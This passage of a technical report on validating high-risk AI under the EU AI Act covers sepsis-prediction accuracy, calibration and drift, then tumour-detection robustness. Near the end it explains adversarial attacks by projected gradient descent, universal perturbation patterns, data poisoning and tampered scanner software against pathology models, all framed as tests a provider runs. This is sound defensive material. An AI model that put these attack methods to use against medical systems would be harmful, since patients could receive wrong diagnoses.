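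*Calibration* is the match between predicted risks and what happens. Of the patients to whom a model assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should develop sepsis. A doctor who weighs that risk against the side effects of a drug needs good calibration, and the AUC cannot reveal whether it is there: halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. One summary measure sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

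calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of patients in the group × gap between predicted and observed risk)

Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for 900 patients, of whom 1% develop sepsis, and a 40% risk for 100 patients, of whom 15% do. The calibration error, averaged over all patients, is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.034, even though the predicted risk is 25 percentage points too high for the patients who would trigger alerts. A provider should therefore publish the gap for each group as well as the average. It should also state whether its scores are meant as probabilities, since a score of 60 in the second version of Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk.

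### Why most alerts were false

Michigan's base rate was 6.6%, its sensitivity 33% and its false positive rate 17% (a specificity of 83%, specificity being the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves alone). The precision formula from the first section gives:

precision = 0.066 × 0.33 / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) = 0.12

About seven in eight alerts were false. Even if the model had caught every case at the same false positive rate, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct. For half the alerts to be correct at its actual sensitivity, the false positive rate would have had to fall from 17% to 2.3%.

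A high AUC does not guarantee high precision. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and the specificity 96%, but only 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 1.8% of the patients analyzed there developed sepsis, so false alarms among 4% of the rest outnumbered correct alerts by four to one.

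### Where the gap came from

*The definition of sepsis* was one cause. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later measured how much a definition can matter. They ran the second version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area and scored the same predictions against three definitions:

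| Definition and main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reports) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model has its best AUC under SEP-1 and its best precision under Sepsis-3, so a provider could pick the definition and measure that make the model look best.

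*The timing of the predictions* had an even larger effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and varied only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
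| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered treatment or tests for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing in the last row, which is the one that matters for an early warning. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant tests before the patient met the formal criteria.

*The inputs* made this worse, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could rise, and the model would appear to predict what the doctor already knew, which is a form of label leakage. To measure this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model without any record of doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, between the second row's predictions and the third's, while Epic's fell by 0.15. Much of the fall in Epic's AUC therefore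 probably came from less information early in the stay, and only the rest suggests leakage. Other providers can run the same comparison by retraining their model without the inputs that record staff decisions.

The patients also differed. Epic had developed the model at three health systems. In a later comparison of nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

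### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might have missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

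The complaint about the threshold is weak. Kamran and colleagues report that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a Michigan hospital committee had chosen 6 for live alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC. The complaint about tuning is stronger, as the results for the second version suggest. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. A hospital that read only "0.76 to 0.83" could not have known that the figures depended on those definitions.

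Epic also argued that the alerts helped patients, and in September 2021 it cited an independent study that linked them to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues discuss another study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after one health system introduced the alerts. They warn that the health system may also have started to recognise milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. This is weak evidence of a benefit, though a model with mediocre accuracy could still help if staff respond well to its few correct alerts.

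### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that combines many decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits after the four health systems had retrained and introduced it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were roughly right.

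Precision was still only 13% to 26% at a sensitivity of 60%. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The analysis also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. In Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

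The Boston results suggest that the new model depends less on doctors' actions. Dutta and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only predictions made before treatment. That finding overstates the model's independence from doctors' actions, because the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Still, 0.75 is far better than the first version's 0.47.

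Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model without local retraining at three other hospitals in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what staff experience, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but muting them for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

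The older results remain relevant because, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second.

### Feedback loops

An alert can change a patient's treatment, which can change the outcome that the hospital records. If the hospital later retrains the model on those records, the model learns partly from its own effects. It is unclear whether the safeguards in Article 15(4) cover a model that learns only when someone retrains it, but Article 10(2)(f) applies to the training data either way.

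When doctors act on alerts and prevent sepsis, the model can look less accurate than it is. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without an alert. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100, so its precision is 30% and its sensitivity 60%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those 60 cases. The records then contain 30 cases among the 200 flagged patients and 40 among the others, which gives a precision of 15% and a sensitivity of 43%. Retraining on these records would teach the model that the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented had been at low risk.

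The loop can also make a bad model look good. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model's introduction and found no significant change. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel out.

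A provider can test for feedback in several ways:

- *Run the model silently.* The system scores patients but staff do not see the results, as in both Boston tests. The outcomes are then free of the new model's influence. A hospital that already relies on the alerts may be unwilling to switch them off, so the best time is before launch.
- *Compare patients on either side of the threshold.* Patients who score just above and just below it should be similar. If orders for antibiotics jump at the threshold, the alerts are changing treatment.
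- *Withhold some alerts at random.* This gives the clearest answer, but becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care.
- *Estimate the missing outcomes.* Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the observed precision with an estimate of how far the model has changed the overall rate of the condition:

true precision = observed precision − (change in rate caused by the model / share of patients flagged)

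In the example, the model lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and flagged 20% of patients, so the corrected precision is 0.15 − (−0.03 / 0.20) = 0.30, which is the true value. The correction worked well in simulations. In a real hospital, it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

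Whichever test it uses, the provider should record which patients triggered an alert that staff could see. Without that record, nobody can separate the affected outcomes before retraining.

### Declaring accuracy with its conditions

Evidence of accuracy starts with a separate test set. Each patient should appear in either the training data or the test data, but not both, because a model may recognise a returning patient's history. The test data should also come from a later period than the training data. Dutta and colleagues trained on visits from early 2023 and tested on visits from March to August 2024. To claim accuracy at new hospitals, the provider needs test data from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

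Each hospital should then validate the model locally before switching on the alerts. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points, the hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases, or about 11,000 visits at a base rate of 3.3%. A small hospital might have to wait months or pool its results with others. The Act does not expressly require deployers to validate locally, but they must follow the instructions for use, so a provider can require local validation in them.

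A declaration that gave only "AUC 0.86" would arguably satisfy Article 15(3), but it would be of little help to a hospital. The results of Tuttle and colleagues would support a much more useful declaration:

- version 2 without local retraining, tested at three hospitals from August to October 2024;
- sepsis according to Sepsis-3, with a base rate of 3.3%;
- alerts at a score of 25 or more, with each patient's highest score counted (for sepsis cases, the highest in the eight hours before onset);
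- sensitivity 62%, false positive rate 12.4% and precision 14.5%;
- precision of about 4% when every hourly prediction counts.

A hospital with a base rate of 1% could then calculate that the warning's precision there would be about 5%, if the error rates stayed the same. The declaration should also include confidence intervals, state which patients were left out, if any, and give results by group (discussed in the face recognition case).

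### Monitoring for drift

Accuracy can also decline after a sound validation when patients, equipment or medical practice change, which is known as drift. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model may have become less accurate, or there may have been more very ill patients. In either case, a monitoring plan should not have to depend on complaints from nurses.

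Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such a plan. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example for another model, in which the hospital reviews calibration and accuracy by group every quarter and revalidates the model if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the base rate shifts by more than 10%. Fixed triggers prevent people from explaining away bad results, but a quarterly review could have missed the surge in Michigan for weeks. Also, if the 10% is a relative change, a hospital with about 100 cases a quarter would exceed it by chance almost a third of the time.

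A better plan would check measures that are available quickly more often than those that take time. The alert rate is available immediately. If a hospital normally flags 18% of patients and sees 1,000 a week, the weekly rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A trigger set three standard errors from the normal rate, below 14.4% or above 21.6%, would rarely go off by chance. Missing data and changes in laboratory codes are just as quick to check. Precision, sensitivity and calibration can't be measured until the outcomes are known, and a small hospital may need several months of cases to estimate them.

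The plan also has to specify who investigates when a trigger goes off, how soon, who may suspend the alerts, and how staff will screen for sepsis in the meantime. The auditor can then compare the log of triggers with what the hospital did about each one.

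## Tumour detection in tissue images: testing robustness to change and to attack

Researchers had to work out after the fact why the sepsis warning lost accuracy at new hospitals. For software that looks for tumours in tissue images, they already know many of the differences between hospitals, so a provider can test the software against them before release.

To diagnose cancer, a pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory has stained to make the cells visible. Many hospitals now scan these slides, and software can search the images for tumours. But laboratories cut and stain tissue in different ways and use different scanners, so the same tumour can look pinker or sharper at one hospital than at another. A pathologist can usually ignore these differences, but they may change a model's output. The software would very probably be high-risk as a medical device, so its provider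 would have to show under Article 15 that it is robust to these differences.

### Accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital

The best-known measurement comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests on unfamiliar data. Its tumour test, Camelyon17-WILDS, uses small patches of lymph node images from five hospitals. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. A standard model of the time correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% of those from a new hospital.

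That gap of 23 points is probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose data sets with large drops. The new hospital's slides may also have been harder to read. A provider can check this by training a second model on data that includes some of the new hospital's slides and testing both models on the rest. If the second model does well, the difficulty of the slides does not explain the gap.

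Results at the new hospital also varied between training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a single run is weak evidence. Three training methods meant to help models cope with differences between hospitals all had lower average accuracy there than ordinary training.

### PathoROB and newer tests

Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, which was trained on a very large number of unlabelled tissue images. The model turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called features, and the developer trains a small classifier on those features to recognise tumours. Like the CV screening firms, the developer depends on a model that someone else trained.

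*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 types of tissue and tumour from 34 medical centres. All 20 had robustness problems. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the work, the features that the models extracted from an image patch could be used to predict which hospital it came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

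PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index. For each patch, it looks at the patches with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour: those with the same tissue type from another hospital (S), and those with a different tissue type from the same hospital (D). It ignores the others. Over all patches:

robustness index = total S / (total S + total D)

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 close neighbours. Five are tumour patches from A, which don't count because they match both its tissue type and its hospital. Four are tumour patches from other hospitals and two are normal patches from A, so this patch alone would give 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. An index of 1 would mean that all the counted neighbours match by tissue type, and an index below 0.5 means that more of them match by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.46 and 0.88.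 An earlier version of the index used a different scale, on which 1 meant that the two kinds of match were equally common, so a provider that cites a score should say which version it used.

The index has a weakness. Most patches in the lymph node data have no close neighbours of either kind, so they drop out of the calculation. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10–46% of patches counted, depending on the model. They instead compared distances, which gives every patch a score:

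margin = (distance to D − distance to S) / (distance to D + distance to S)

Each distance is the average to the five nearest neighbours of that kind, and a negative margin means that the hospital has more influence than the tissue. Of 20 specialised models, 13 had a positive median margin on the lymph node data. But every model had some patches with a negative or zero margin, and their share ranged from 9% to 99% across models. A general image model included for comparison, trained on ordinary images instead of tissue, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 specialised models. Training on more tissue images evidently does not guarantee that a model becomes robust to differences in staining.

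### How a model learns to recognise the hospital

Pretraining rewards a foundation model for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images. A laboratory's stain colour recurs in all its slides, so the model captures it along with the shapes of the cells. This does no harm until the developer trains a classifier on data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cancer centre and a screening clinic each supply 100 slides:

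| | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 80 | 20 |
| Screening clinic | 20 | 80 |

A classifier that recognised only which hospital a slide came from would classify 160 of the 200 slides correctly. If the provider tested it on more slides with the same mix, it would still score 80%. At a hospital whose stain resembles the clinic's, it could miss most tumours.

Cramér's V measures how closely hospital and diagnosis go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With two hospitals and two diagnoses:

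V = √(χ² / number of slides)

χ² is the sum, over the four cells, of (observed − expected)² / expected. If hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, each cell here would hold 50 slides, so χ² = 4 × 30² / 50 = 72 and V = √(72 / 200) = 0.6. A provider can calculate this for its own training data in minutes, provided that it recorded which hospital each slide came from.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained classifiers on data sets with V set at five levels from 0 to 1 and tested them on slides where hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Across six foundation models and four data sets, accuracy fell as V rose. This is strong evidence that classifiers use the shortcut, because nothing else about the test changed. However, accuracy varied by model, from 65% to 85% when averaged over all levels of V and all data sets.

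Removing the hospital's signature afterwards is difficult. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction, and it lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and data. Further training of the foundation model seems more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with no loss of performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports higher scores for every model it covers, up to about 0.9. Developers who tune their models to raise a benchmark score need a separate test of whether the models work at a new hospital.

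### What the ISO standards require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. In a draft of part 3, ISO (2025) sets out statistical methods, which estimate robustness from test results. The draft requires an organisation to describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work, list the changes it should withstand, and fix and justify thresholds before the assessment. The organisation must test those changes separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. For example, a slide can be both faintly stained and slightly out of focus.

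One of the draft's measures is the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop stays below the threshold. A poor model can pass this test while a better one fails. With a threshold of 3 points, a model that falls from 70% to 69% passes, and one that falls from 95% to 90% fails. A provider should also set a minimum performance under the altered conditions.

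### Testing at held-out hospitals

The most direct test is to keep some hospitals out of development entirely:

1. Set aside every slide from one hospital before any training.
2. Train on the other hospitals, but keep one of them for choosing settings and the alert threshold.
3. Test the finished model once on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat with a different hospital each time, and report every result as well as the average.

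The provider must also check that the foundation model was not trained on the test slides. Midnight-12k, one of the models that Grisi and colleagues tested, ranked seventh on the lymph node data but first on a data set from the same public archive as its training images. Overlap between the training and test images may explain part of this difference, although the model also ranked first on a third data set.

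A pass shows that the system works at these hospitals with all their real differences, including ones that nobody thought to list. It is much weaker evidence about other hospitals, because the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals, not the number of patches. If a system passes at five hospitals picked at random, it could still fail at as many as 45% of all hospitals (at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The test mainly requires agreements to share data and pathologists' time to label the slides.

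A provider without enough hospitals can imitate the test by grouping similar images and holding out whole groups. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) did this with 12 foundation models on four data sets. The average AUC fell by 0.02 on one data set and by 0.23 on another, although the second drop was partly due to patients who appeared in both training and test data under the ordinary split. A drop is a useful warning sign, but the differences between groups may not resemble those between real hospitals.

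### Graded corruptions

The provider can also alter images on purpose and watch how performance changes:

1. Ask laboratory staff which faults occur, such as blur, faint stain, dust or heavy file compression.
2. Measure how strong they get in practice, for instance by scanning the same slides on several machines.
3. Apply each fault to the test images at, say, five strengths.
4. Plot performance against strength and compare it with the threshold.

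This takes little work because the images don't need to be labelled again. An image labelled as showing a tumour can keep that label after it is blurred, unless the blur is so strong that a pathologist could no longer recognise the tumour.

Yajnik and colleagues applied 11 such changes and averaged the AUC over all strengths of each. Noise, brightness and compression lowered the AUC most, to averages of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Changes in stain and colour gave averages of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zoom gave 0.8 to 1.0. The AUC could fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because the researchers searched for the most harmful version of each change at each strength. Random faults of the same size would probably do less harm. The ranking also depends on how strong they made each change.

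An average AUC doesn't show how performance changes with strength. A model with AUCs of 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.70 and 0.60 at five increasing strengths has the same average as one that scores 0.83 throughout. The first model is much better if the two highest strengths never occur in practice, so a provider should publish the AUC at each strength.

Passing a robustness test shows only that a model is robust to the changes tested. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models in the experiment by Yajnik and colleagues, yet Grisi and colleagues found that the hospital won or tied for 93% of its patches. A model can evidently tolerate noise and blur and still rely on the hospital's signature.

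*How many trials are enough?* If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 random trials, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials have to be independent, so 300 patches from ten slides do not count as 300 trials. The result also applies only to changes drawn in the same way. A provider that tested only random blur has not learned how the detector handles changes in stain or changes that someone chooses deliberately.

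### Searching for the worst case

An attacker can move a model's score much further than random changes of the same size can. A patch in Camelyon17-WILDS has 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each, or 27,648 numbers. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score, and that each number can change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × √27,648 = 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score in the same direction, which moves it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 27,648 = 2.8, or 166 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers exploit the same effect.

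To find such an adversarial example, the tester looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping every pixel within a distance ε of the original:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y the correct diagnosis and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual method, projected gradient descent, works in small steps:

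1. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every value slightly in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε.
4. Repeat, often from several starting points, and record whether the diagnosis changes.

The test result is the share of images whose classification the tester could change at each ε. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) ran this search on models that distinguish types of kidney cancer. Under the strongest of three faint attacks, the AUC of an older type of network fell from 0.96 to 0.43, while that of a transformer, the design behind most current foundation models, fell only to 0.83. Training the older network on attacked images kept its AUC at 0.93 under the same attack and lowered its AUC on normal images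 by less than 0.01. This training worked much less well on a harder task with stomach cancer.

Newer results suggest that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues were too optimistic in recommending transformers as inherently better protected. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created a single faint noise pattern that can mislead a model on almost any tissue image. They optimised it on one model, UNI2-h, whose accuracy at telling apart nine types of tissue fell from 97% to 12%, about the same as guessing. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of six other models that they had not used to make it. Virchow2's accuracy, for instance, fell from 97% to 26%.

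The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The pattern changed pixel values by up to 20, about 8% of the usual brightness range, and the 2022 experiment also found that transformers fail against attacks that strong. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but on one other data set the changes were clearly visible. The effect was also smaller on whole slides, where a system combines many patches. Overall accuracy across several diagnostic tasks fell from 54% to 49%, though accuracy on one of them, predicting whether a tumour responds to oestrogen, fell from 79% to 61%.

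Blurring the images removed most of the standard attack's effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need. The defence largely failed when the researchers designed the pattern to account for the blur. Passing a worst-case search therefore proves only that the attack tested failed with the knowledge and effort the attacker had. Projected gradient descent, which needs access to the model's internals, took Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues 2.5 to 4.4 seconds per image. An attack that works without that access took 30 to 48 seconds.

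### Would anyone attack a hospital's slides?

There is a good argument that this threat is unrealistic. An attacker has to alter the image after the scanner produces it and before the model reads it. Anyone with that much access to a hospital's network could more easily swap two patients' files, edit the report, or lock the system and demand a ransom. And a pathologist who looks at the slide would still see the tumour.

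The universal pattern weakens the first part of this argument, because an attacker can use it without knowing the patient or the hospital's model. Tampered scanner software could add the same noise to every slide, which would be harder to notice than a swapped file. The second part depends on what the model is used for. A pathologist can check a cancer diagnosis, but Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check a prediction of how a patient will respond to therapy, and errors would emerge only later. Someone with money at stake in a drug trial might have a motive to alter such predictions.

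Ordinary differences between hospitals still seem much more likely to harm patients than deliberate noise, so a provider with a limited budget should spend most of it on testing with data from held-out hospitals. It should also run the worst-case search, which takes fairly little compute if the provider has the model's weights.

### Formal guarantees

A formal method can prove that no change within the distance ε alters the diagnosis. One approach calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a model's score is 2a − b, and a positive score means tumour. If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and each can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is still positive, so no permitted change can hide this tumour. In a large network, the ranges widen at every layer and often become too wide to prove that the diagnosis will hold, even when no permitted change would alter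 it.

*Randomised smoothing* works for larger models. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and lets the majority decide. If a share p of copies (more than half) gives the same answer, no change smaller than this distance can overturn the vote:

distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts p into standard deviations. In practice, the provider estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. It is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so spread evenly over the 27,648 values of a small patch it allows each to change by only 0.0014, or 0.14% of the range.

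Certification is the only kind of pass that holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. But it covers one image at a time and only very small changes to the pixels. A different stain changes them far more, so a certified system can still fail at a hospital that stains its slides differently. Certification also takes thousands of model runs per image, and the added noise reduces accuracy somewhat. The ISO draft describes a similar trade-off in which formal methods can give guarantees but may not be able to check every property, while statistical methods explore more widely without guaranteeing anything.

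### The attacks listed in Article 15(5)

Adversarial examples are one of five threats that Article 15(5) names. The provider needs measures against each "where appropriate", and each calls for its own test:

- *Data poisoning.* An attacker might add a small mark to some tumour slides and label them healthy. The tester plants such slides in a copy of the data, checks whether the provider's controls find them, then retrains the model and sees whether the mark hides tumours.
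- *Model poisoning.* An attacker might tamper with a foundation model before the provider downloads it. The tester compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published, and runs reference images whose correct outputs are known.
- *Adversarial examples.* The tester runs the worst-case search, both with full access to the model and with patterns made on other models.
- *Confidentiality attacks.* An attacker tries to extract the model or information about its training data. The tester can try to guess from the outputs whether a patient's slide was in the training set. With equal numbers of both kinds, a success rate well above 50% means that the model leaks information.
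- *Model flaws.* The Act does not define these. A reasonable test gives experts time to look for any weakness they can exploit, including the hospital shortcut.

The draft standard on this subject, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, follows the same list and covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each threat. It has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and leaks, on what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. According to its introduction, nobody can eliminate all these risks. It also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if the technical documentation justifies the choice. This is sensible for a field that changes so quickly, but the auditor must then judge whether the justification is good enough.

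The draft matters more for tumour detection than for many other products, because medical devices cannot use the alternative route through the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Declining to answer

A system that detects that a slide is unfamiliar can leave it unclassified and pass it to a pathologist. The ISO draft allows this as a way to achieve robustness, but a provider that uses it has to test how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs. Passing these slides to a pathologist also fits the backup and fail-safe plans that Article 15(4) mentions.

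The model's confidence can be a misleading signal, since the classifier in the PathoROB study was confident when it called a malignant patch normal. A better signal is how far the slide's features lie from those in the training data. Because foundation model features clearly reflect which hospital a slide came from, a slide from a new laboratory should often stand out. This does not help when the training data included slides from that hospital and the classifier learned the wrong association with it.

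In this invented example, a laboratory sends 1,000 slides, 900 from familiar scanners and 100 from a new one. The model misclassifies 4% of the slides from familiar scanners and 25% of those from the new one. The detector rejects 5% of the slides from familiar scanners and 80% of those from the new one.

| | Slides the model reads | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% |
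| With the detector | 875 | 39 | 4.5% |

Lowering the error rate this way gives pathologists 125 extra slides to review, so the provider should always report the share of slides answered along with the error rate. Otherwise it could make the model look better by having it decline every difficult case. The provider should also break down the declined slides by hospital and tumour type, because a system that declines most of one hospital's slides is safe there but hardly useful.

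The fallback to human review needs a separate test. The tester can feed in slides from another organ, blank glass slides and images from an unsupported scanner, and check that a person actually sees each one and is told clearly why it was referred.

### Records to keep

An auditor should be able to see what the provider tried, how hard it tried and what broke. The file should contain:

- the hospital, scanner, staining method and date for each slide, with a count of diagnoses by hospital;
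- the hospitals held out, and evidence that nobody used their slides for training or tuning;
- the foundation model's version and digital fingerprint, with what its developer has disclosed about its training data;
- each kind of corruption, the range of strengths, the reason for that range and the result at every level;
- each attack method, with ε and its scale, the number of steps and restarts, and what the tester knew about the model;
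- for any formal guarantee, the distance it covers and the share of images for which the proof succeeded;
- the images that failed;
- the thresholds, and when the provider set them;
- every slide the system declined in use, why, and what the pathologist concluded.

The strength of an attack with a given ε depends on the scale, which is easy to leave out. A limit of 0.1 allows a strong attack on a scale from 0 to 1 but hardly any change to the image on a scale from 0 to 255.

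## Police face recognition: error rates by group and the two-person check

A mistake in a police face search can affect someone who was nowhere near the crime, because the software compares an unknown suspect's face with photographs of other people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has tested how often such mistakes happen and to whom. Its 2023 report mainly covered live face recognition in the street, and a second report, released in December 2025, covered searches of the national police database.

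The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police. NPL's test method is still relevant to the Act because Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, and an EU provider would need the same kinds of figures for Articles 10, 13 and 15. NPL also followed international standards for biometric testing (ISO/IEC 19795), and two of the three algorithms discussed here come from EU companies, Germany's Cognitec and France's Idemia.

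### How a face search works

The police submit a photograph, such as a still from a security camera. The search then has four steps:

1. The software turns the face into a list of numbers.
2. It compares them with the numbers for every face in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It discards the faces that score below a threshold.
4. It returns the others as a candidate list, most similar first, for a person to check.

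Live recognition works in much the same way, but a camera supplies the faces of passers-by, the database is a short watchlist, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert.

Here a false positive is a search that returns a candidate for someone who is not in the database, and a false negative is a search that fails to find someone who is. Without a threshold, the false positive rate is 100%, because the software always returns the most similar faces in the database.

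The size of the database matters as much as the algorithm:

expected false matches = faces in the database × false match rate per comparison

Suppose photographs of two different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A search of 10 million faces then yields about 10 false matches. Even if the suspect is in the database and the software finds him, only one of about 11 candidates is the right person. A provider that declares a false match rate per comparison should therefore also state how many false matches to expect per search in a database of the customer's size.

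### The live test

The first report, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), tested NEC's NeoFace software. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them through agencies for film extras and the under-18s from the police cadets. In the summer of 2022, they walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later replayed the video against the volunteers' own photographs to measure how often the software missed them, and against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people to measure how often it mistook them for someone else.

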